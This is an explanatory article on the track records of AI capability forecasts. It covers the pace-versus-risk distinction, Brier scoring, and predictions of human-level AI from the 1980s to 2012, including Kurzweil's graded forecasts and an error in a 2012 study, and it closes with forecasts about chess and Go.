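# How well skeptics and proponents of near-term AI risk have forecast AI capabilities

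## The two camps, and how a forecast is scored

Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers, economists and company executives have publicly predicted for decades what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and by when. By December 2026, enough of the dates had passed to compare their records. Much of the interest in those records comes from a dispute about AI's dangers. Risk proponents hold that AI may cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, within years or a few decades. Risk skeptics hold that such harm is very unlikely or far off. People on both sides cite the other side's failed predictions about AI's abilities as a reason to distrust its judgment of the danger.

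That inference needs care, because abilities and danger are separate questions. A person's pace view is how fast they expect AI capabilities to grow, and their risk view is how much harm they expect to follow. Risk depends partly on pace, but also on the goals AI systems come to have, whether people can still control them, and how governments respond.

### Pace and danger

Commentators often place views in the debate on a single spectrum. In October 2025, the journalist Timothy B. Lee did this in his newsletter Understanding AI. He put people who expect human-level AI soon at one end, including the writer Nate Soares, who believes superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He put skeptics who think AI is overhyped and practically useless at the other end. A single spectrum conflates how fast AI will improve, how useful it is today, and how dangerous it will become.

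People who agree about AI risk can still disagree about how fast AI will progress. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the three founders of Mechanize, jointly wrote a rebuttal of the case that current trends will probably end in human extinction, which *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* summarizes. Yet when Barnett and Erdil debated when AI would push US economic growth above 5% a year, Barnett estimated 2035–2040 and Erdil 2055–2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Erdil expected it later because AI had made slow progress on common sense, physical tasks and acting independently.

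People can also agree on a capability and disagree about its consequences. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Both groups gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by then was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned.

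All four combinations of pace and risk view have real holders:

- Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post quoted by Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects fast progress and great danger. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* the group expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within 2 to 10 years.
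- Barnett (2024), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, described views that made him more optimistic about AI than his peers and less inclined to support heavy regulation.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, rejects extinction by 2030 but thinks the power gathering in a few AI companies is itself highly dangerous.
- Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Erdil belongs with him on both questions, though he gives dates and Jordan does not.

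| | Expects great danger | Expects little danger, or only far off |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects fast progress** | Evan Hubinger; the AI Futures Project | Matthew Barnett |
| **Expects slower progress** | Gary Marcus (harm through companies and concentrated power) | Ege Erdil; Michael I. Jordan |

Marcus fits his cell only loosely, since he fears harm from people using AI rather than from machines taking over. Surveys suggest that others belong in the cell too. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues gave machines even odds of outperforming humans at every task only by 2047, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a finding that about 40% of such researchers saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Neither figure shows how many researchers hold both views.

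The two views were still correlated when Field asked 111 AI experts separately whether human-level AI was too far away to worry about and whether people overstate the catastrophic risks. The match was imperfect, since respondents from industry were slightly less likely than academics to call such AI too distant but slightly more likely to call the risks overstated. Only about 18 of the 111 were from industry, so this difference is weak evidence.

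Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, goes further and argues that the disagreement over danger is still mostly about pace. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she writes that many people who do not worry about extinction now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, within ten years. They doubt that the physical world will change quickly afterwards. She proposes imagining AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human rate, each calendar year would then bring. Some people answer "centuries" and others "about one". If she is right, a view about pace has two parts, when AGI arrives and how fast the world changes afterwards. Almost every forecast that has come due bears on the arrival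 date.

The labels in the table are also relative. Barnett argued the "short timelines" side against Erdil, but his dates are later than those of the AI Futures Project. Stated probabilities of catastrophe are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for prominent people from 10–20% for the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that many such estimates have no time limit and that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

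### Who makes the forecasts

Public forecasts of AI come mainly from these research communities and other groups:

- machine learning researchers and other computer scientists
- AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI under control
- leaders of AI companies
- cognitive scientists, including psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists
- philosophers
- economists
- experts in the task at issue, such as mathematicians or chess and Go players
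- superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments
- futurists and technology writers
- the general public, usually as a comparison group

Sorting individuals into these groups is imprecise. Jordan became known for his work in machine learning, but he now heads a research chair on "markets and learning" in Paris and treats AI as an economic phenomenon. He could count as a computer scientist or as something close to an economist. People in the same field can also hold different opinions. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of work, but Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

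People also choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that someone who expects rapid progress is more likely to go into AI, and even more likely to work on AGI, so those groups would give early dates even if their expertise gave them no insight into timelines. Among the public statements since 2000 in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for AGI researchers (13 statements) and 2051 for other AI researchers (16 statements). These samples are small, and the gap could reflect either self-selection or AGI researchers' greater knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the same ambiguity in company leaders, who have reasons to hype their own work but also see the next generation of systems first.

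Study organizers also influence who ends up in each group. In the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, while the concerned group consisted of domain experts recommended by staff at the project's funder and by members of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which AI risk is a major cause. A gap between the two groups could come from their professions or from the organizers picking people who already disagreed. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

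Forecasters also change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's future impact twice, nine months apart, and about a quarter of them changed their answer by more than one point on a scale that runs to ten. The AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November 2026 headline of a report by Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, quoted a blunter reversal. A fair score therefore applies to a dated statement, and only loosely to the person who made it.

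### What makes a statement scorable

A forecast can be scored if it names an event, a date, a probability and a way to decide afterwards whether the event happened. Deciding whether it happened is called resolution. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy built these parts into a form for its staff, which *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reproduces. The writer fills in "With X% confidence", then the prediction, then a deadline, ideally a calendar date rather than "in 1 year". Someone later marks the entry true, false or not assessed.

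Most older forecasts lack at least one of these parts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for past long-range forecasts to score and found few he could learn from. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to check, but a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is too vague. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that passed IQ tests and could do nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. Forecasts without probabilities are just as hard to score. If half of a person's predictions come true, they did well if they were 50% sure of each, but poorly if they were 90% sure.

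Deciding whether a forecast came true can take judgment even when its wording looks careful. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when various tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) had to decide which of 32 such tasks had become feasible, using only what laboratories had disclosed. He judged that 10 had, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

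A forecast without probabilities can still be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) divided the measured speed of progress by the speed in their own scenario, so 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. This ratio shows how far off a forecast was, which a true-or-false verdict does not, but it doesn't show how confident the forecasters had reason to be.

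### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities given and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores about 0.33 on average.

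Take two forecasters and three capability milestones, each with the same deadline. The optimist, who expects rapid progress, gives each milestone 80%. The doubter gives each 10%. If AI reaches two of the three in time, the optimist's squared gaps are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.24. The doubter's are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.54. The other possible outcomes come out as follows:

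| Milestones reached | Optimist (80% each) | Doubter (10% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Even when two of the three events happen, the optimist barely beats someone who answers 50% every time. Over a longer list, the optimist beats the doubter only if more than 45% of the events happen, which is the midpoint between their two forecasts.

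Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

Three events are far too few to rank forecasters by their scores. Even thirty may amount to fewer than thirty independent tests, because AI milestones tend to come early or late together, depending on how fast the field is progressing. Scores on different questions are also hard to compare, since a person can score very well by forecasting only obvious outcomes.

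A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. If five of ten events happen, someone who gave all ten a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Someone who gave 90% to the five that happened and 10% to the five that did not is underconfident and so slightly miscalibrated, but scores a much better 0.01. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts, and Levermore's analysis had only seven at the 50% level and one at the 90% level.

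### Deadlines and impossibility claims

Many of the best-known statements about AI don't include a probability. Some are deadline claims, such as "by 2025 AI will do X", which fail if the date passes and AI hasn't done X. Others are impossibility claims, such as "AI of this kind cannot do X", which fail only when AI does X. No date can prove an impossibility claim right, because someone might still do X later. Even after AI does X, the person who made the claim may reply that the successful system was of a different kind, for instance because it combined a neural network with a conventional search program.

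A list of missed deadlines therefore contains mostly errors by optimists, while a list of overturned impossibility claims contains mostly errors by skeptics of AI progress. The anonymous website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* is a list of the first kind. It has 34 entries, dated from 1958 to 2026, and marks 20 of them as already wrong. The collection is evidence that prominent people have often set dates too early, but it cannot show that optimists err more often than skeptics, because every entry predicts that AI will do something or bring something about, and none comes from a skeptic.

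The number of claims of each type further distorts the comparison. AI Impacts found that most recorded predictions of human-level AI came from people working in AI, a group that probably leans toward early dates, so anyone collecting deadlines will find many early ones. Tallies can also favor famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades "the loudest public predictions", and by August 2026 it had found one of five settled claims correct. Two months later, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored the forecasts of whole groups over 18 months and concluded that nearly all of them except company leaders had underestimated progress. Both tallies can be accurate, because bold deadlines can fail even when typical expectations are too low.

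Probabilities remove part of the problem, but the choice of time span can still determine who scores better. Suppose AI reaches a milestone in the tenth year of a contest. At the start of each year, the optimist gave it an 80% chance of arriving that year, and the doubter gave it 10%. Scored year by year, the doubter wins, 0.09 to 0.58, because the milestone didn't arrive in nine of the ten years. But the same yearly forecasts imply a chance of reaching the milestone within the decade of nearly 100% for the optimist and about 65% for the doubter. Scored on that single question, the optimist wins, almost 0 to 0.12.

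A claim that something is impossible can be scored once someone attaches a date and a probability to it. A forecast of "less than a 5% chance by the end of 2030" can score well or badly, and an optimist can give a probability for the same event.

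## Public predictions of human-level AI, 1980s to 2012

People who predicted human-level AI between the 1980s and 2012 gave dates, set targets for large projects or issued warnings, but almost none gave a probability. Scoring them mostly means comparing their exact words with what happened, and those words sometimes differ from the versions people repeat.

### Two projects and a warning

The 1980s began with little talk of human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI, traced many early predictions to their sources, and concluded that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Opinion was divided even during that peak. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50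 years. No such computer existed by 2022, so the group that expected it to take more than 50 years was the most accurate.

Investment in AI revived in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. When the project ended in 1992, its computer scientists had built parallel machines for logical inference, but not the promised computers that could reason and converse.

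The United States responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc there in 1984, a planned ten-year effort to write down human common sense by hand as facts and rules. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. It could not do so after ten years, and decades of further work did not give it human-level common sense. Both projects missed their targets, although "intelligent computers" is too vague to score precisely.

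A warning from 1984 proved more accurate. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the main American AI conference in 1984 on whether expectations had risen too high. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, said that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had often done little more than read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior defense officials. Schank also admitted that ten years earlier he had told a colleague he could solve certain problems within a decade, and that he now doubted he could solve them in fifty years.

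Other panelists knew the same facts but were less worried. Drew McDermott, also at Yale, described a worst case in which the Pentagon's AI program and the Fifth Generation both failed, every start-up closed and research money disappeared. He thought even a milder version of this "AI Winter", as some people were already calling it, was unlikely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shakeout among companies and continued government funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support.

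Commercial interest and funding fell sharply in the late 1980s, so Schank had the direction right, but he named no date or amount. *This week in The History of AI* credits both Schank and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the warning, as popular accounts often do, but Minsky was not on the panel.

### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, opened his 1988 book *Mind Children* by predicting that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). The fifty years end in 2038.

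Moravec based his forecast on computer hardware. He compared the circuits of the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match the retina and ten trillion to match the whole brain. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in 1999, he raised the requirement to 100 trillion instructions per second and predicted that robots would only start to rival human intelligence by 2050. This was a weaker claim than his 1988 forecast, and its date was twelve years later. The original forecast, for 2038, cannot be checked yet.

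Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, also relied on the growth of computing power, although this was an uncertain basis for prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another suspected they might be short by a factor of ten billion.

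Vinge's paper contains three statements about timing, and they lead to different verdicts:

- The abstract reads: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The thirty years ended in March 2023. Someone could still argue that the means existed by then and that nobody had yet put them to full use.
- In the body, Vinge wrote that he believed the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would itself occur during the next thirty years. This was wrong.
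- He then added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The first half held, and the second half is open until the end of 2030.

Vinge gave the range because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and he wanted to avoid a deadline that would get later as time passed. The fixed dates make the range the better statement to score, though "surprised" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance. The event is also broad, because Vinge allowed for superhuman intelligence through AI alone, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

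### Grading Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made far more predictions that can be checked. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and of 2019 in dozens of short statements. He was already known for predicting in the 1980s that a computer would beat the best human chess players around 1998; one did in 1997. By his own count, either 102 of 108 (94%) or 127 of 147 (86%) of his predictions for 2009 were right.

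For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The corresponding figures for a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, were 30% and 57%. The first group rated the statements in random order, while the second chose which ones to rate, so the gap may partly come from which statements each group rated most.

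The exercise, also published as *Assessing Kurzweil*, gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, for his predictions to come true, but no benefit of the doubt for vague wording. Trivial statements counted as much as any others. One volunteer marked it false that "intelligent roads" would carry long-distance traffic and true that local roads would remain mostly conventional, so Kurzweil earned one hit and one miss for a single failed forecast.

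Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers giving 3,078 ratings to 105 statements. The predictions did much worse this time. About half the ratings were "false", another 15% were "weakly false", and only about 24% were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, which they rated false and which all concerned virtual reality or lifelike remote presence. Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, arguably came true a year late because of the pandemic. A reader of the first grading thought that Kurzweil's forecasts about software, such as translation apps for ordinary conversation, had held up better than those about hardware and biology.

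These percentages show that Kurzweil graded himself far too generously. They don't allow a comparison with other forecasters, because nobody graded a comparable set of another author's 1999 predictions in the same way. Armstrong suspected that most people would have done much worse. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh judged Kurzweil's record surprisingly good and his self-assessment very inaccurate. Many of the graded predictions have little to do with AI. His main AI forecast is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's.

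### The collection of 95 predictions

Famous statements are a poor sample of what a field believed. A better sample comes from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which paid two researchers to search the literature systematically. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*.

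The statements came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year in *AI timeline prediction data*. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median of a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgment, since they could mean a range or an endpoint. The list includes Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he counted as non-expert and no longer stood by.

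Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. They also clustered 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labeled "expert", 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failed ones. Armstrong had made the same claim in August 2012, in *AI timeline predictions*.

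"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

### The spreadsheet error

The comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, had been working with the same published data, and Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains how she traced it:

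1. Armstrong and Sotala reported 62 expert and 33 non-expert predictions, but their public spreadsheet has no column that divides people into experts and non-experts.
2. It does have eight columns for how each person reached the prediction. The categories include causal models, philosophical arguments, "expert authority" and "non-expert authority".
3. The "expert authority" column marks exactly 62 predictions, which leaves 33.
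4. Sotala agreed that someone must have read this column as "is this person an expert?", and both authors accepted that the finding was based on an error.

In the spreadsheet, "expert authority" appears to mean either that an expert relied on intuition without giving further reasons or that a non-expert relied on the opinions of experts. The "non-expert" group therefore included AI researchers who built models, and the "expert" group could include journalists who quoted AI researchers.

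Kurzweil, Moravec, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician I. J. Good each had at least one prediction classed as expert and at least one classed as non-expert. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts. The journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, although he is a doubtful source even for other people's views. His 1970 article in *Life* quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Muehlhauser found that Minsky had strongly denied saying it.

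Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, with about thirty more dubious for other reasons, so the column does overlap with real expertise. She didn't have time to reclassify everyone and repeat the test. Because the 2012 paper never compared AI experts with laypeople, it doesn't support the conclusion that the two groups predict no differently. The error doesn't prove that they predict differently, either.

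Even if the labels had been correct, the comparison would have covered only the dates people gave, and two groups can give similar dates for good or bad reasons. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that their result did not rule out experts being more accurate.

Several of their other points still hold because they don't depend on the mislabeled column. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions as a whole vary widely. They also argued on theoretical grounds that people become good judges when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, which nobody predicting the first human-level AI can get. Finally, they distinguished progress through "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs new insights. A forecast based on hardware, like Moravec's, works only if grind is enough, and they found that many forecasters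 who relied on hardware did not argue that it was.

### The groups compared again

AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned up the collection, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and statements that were not about general AI. It also added some missing predictions, leaving 65. Its staff then sorted the predictors by apparent field.

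They also interpreted the dates differently, recording for each statement the earliest year by which the person's words implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. If someone said only that AI would exist by 3000, they would record 3000, even if that person privately expected it much sooner. The medians below are therefore closer to upper limits than to best guesses.

The two right-hand columns show how far in the future each group placed human-level AI. Armstrong supplied these figures in a table to replace the faulty comparison, and Grace published the table with her correction.

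| Group | Median, before 2000 (predictions) | Median, since 2000 (predictions) | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | none | 2033 (13) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2031 (6) | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2024 | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' page about group differences lists only four pre-2000 values under five headings, so 1988 appears under AGI researchers when it belongs under other AI researchers. The dataset page has a dash for AGI researchers because the collection contains none from before 2000. The pages also differ by a year in two places, giving 2030 or 2031 for recent futurists and 2024 or 2025 for all early predictions.

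Recent AGI researchers and futurists gave the earliest dates, other AI researchers gave later ones, and people outside these three groups gave the latest. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". His percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so changing one prediction in the last group would shift its percentages by more than 12 points. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is based on more predictions, so it is harder to dismiss.

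Only two of these median dates have passed, 1988 for AI researchers and 2024 for all predictions, and both were too early. The 1988 median is weak evidence about AI researchers in general because it comes from seven predictions, most of them made very early in the field's history. All six predictions in the collection from before 1980 placed human-level AI less than 30 years away. AI Impacts found that, excluding those six, people predicting before and after 2000 placed it about equally far away. Although people who keep predicting human-level AI in "about twenty years" will eventually be right, this pattern suggests that the predictions came from habit more than evidence.

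### Selection into a field

Self-selection alone could produce gaps of this size. Imagine a large group whose dates for human-level AI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2110, and suppose that none of them knows more than the others. The median is 2070. Now let the half with the earlier dates go into AI, and let the earlier half of those work on AGI. The medians become:

- 2040 for AGI researchers
- 2060 for other AI researchers
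- 2090 for everyone who stayed out

Real people sort themselves less neatly, but the example produces a twenty-year gap between the two groups of researchers without any difference in knowledge. It also biases the public record by twenty years, because the whole group's median is still 2070, but the published median is 2050 if only the people in AI publish predictions. About 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. The organization used the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the effect. The gap was about two decades between AGI and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and outsiders.

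Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, noted that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. She considered three possible explanations: selection, greater knowledge, and the common tendency to be too optimistic about one's own projects.

Grace asked whether the distribution of predictions could show why AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the wider AI group. Overoptimism might shorten every predicted wait by the same proportion. Selection would make the AGI researchers' predictions look like the early part of the wider group's, while real knowledge might put their dates in a narrower range. There were too few predictions for her to tell these patterns apart, but she found it hard to believe that selection played no part.

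Selection into the field is a reason not to treat AGI researchers' early dates as a sign of knowledge, but the dates could still be right. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, their forecasts will have been closer than their colleagues'. To reduce the selection effect, 80,000 Hours also consults a wider pool of AI researchers than those working directly on AGI, which large surveys have made possible since 2016.

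Public predictions also come only from people who choose to make them. AI Impacts compared the public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. The surveys gave later dates in about half the cases and similar dates in the rest, with a typical difference of around a decade. The true gap may be larger, because the surveys usually asked for the year at which AI became more likely than not, and people making public statements may name a later year than they would if asked that question.

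## Chess and Go: two milestones forecast by many fields

Forecasts about board games are easier to score than forecasts of human-level AI, because everyone can agree on who won. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. Engineers, philosophers, a cognitive scientist, an astrophysicist and Kasparov had all commented beforehand on whether or when machines would play at this level.

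### Forecasts about chess

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess in ten years. It took forty, as Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007).

By contrast, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his well-known book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs that could do so "will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and might say that they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He gave no date, but Deep Blue proved him wrong because it could only play chess. An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 but could beat almost anyone else, and Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, already called the prediction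 thoroughly disproved at that point.

In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Martin and Williams (2025) checked the writings of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and leading critic of AI, and concluded that he did not hold the view that computers would never play good chess, though many people have credited him with that prediction. In a 1965 report, Dreyfus wrote that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, as they are in chess. But he also listed chess and Go there as "uncomputable games", because no machine could search every continuation and he doubted that programmers could write down the judgment that lets experts ignore most of them. He set no date, so his forecast cannot be scored by how many years it was off.

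In 1984, a conference panel could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988, a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Ten months later, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), its builders, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, expected its successor to beat the world champion "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov told them that such a machine might defeat most grandmasters, but not Karpov or him.

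Ray Kurzweil's chess forecast, in a 1990 book, came close. Ross Dawson's *Ray Kurzweil* quotes him as expecting a computer champion "before the end of the century", while The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gives his date as 1998.

Many experts were still too pessimistic in the final year. Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher from the 1984 panel on AI's prospects, admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he told his students in 1996 it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. Most experts predicted before the 1997 match that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, but he scored two and a half.

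### The steady rise in chess ratings

Chess players have numerical ratings based on their results, and the same scale works for machines. A player rated 200 to 300 points above an opponent wins about four games in five. Hsu and colleagues listed the levels that the leading programs had reached:

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | about 1500 |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | 2000 |
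| 1983 | Belle | 2200 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 |

The world champion's level was about 2900. From 1979 to 1990 the programs gained about 50 points a year, and at that pace they would gain the remaining 348 points in seven years, by 1997. The exact match with the actual year is partly luck, but a straight line through any two rows of the table reaches 2900 between 1997 and 2002. The 1984 panel already had the data in three of the four rows.

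The rise was steady because of how these programs searched through possible moves and replies. Each extra move of depth (a "ply") added about 200 rating points but, with standard shortcuts, required examining about six times as many positions. Computer speed grew exponentially, so search depth and playing strength rose roughly in a straight line.

Hsu's team applied this rule to the machine they were planning, which was to be 1,000 times faster than Deep Thought. That speed would add almost four plies, or nearly 800 points, and give the machine a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. The forecast was five years early, partly because the machine took longer to build than planned, and even then it searched 200 million positions per second instead of a billion.

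The rule also seems to have overstated the benefit of speed. It implies a rating of about 3200 at 200 million positions per second, enough to win most games against Kasparov, but Deep Blue won the match by only one point. Six games are too few to measure strength, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the highest machine rating did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. Chance also affected the date of the milestone. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, he would have tied the match.

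### Forecasts about Go

After Deep Blue's win, attention turned to Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Johnson (1997), in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, reported that an amateur with perhaps a year's experience could still beat the best programs. A player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, so a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look as many moves ahead on a single turn. Judging who was ahead in the resulting positions would also be hard, because Go has no equivalent of counting the pieces in chess. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told Johnson that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and that it might take even longer.

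Hsu disagreed. In 2007 he wrote that engineers could build a champion-level Go machine within ten years by the method that had worked for chess, using hardware up to a million times faster than Deep Blue. Engineers did build one in that time, but by a different method. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, a newer technique. According to the *Wired* article excerpted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Hsu had doubted that this technique would play a significant role in a machine that could beat the best players.

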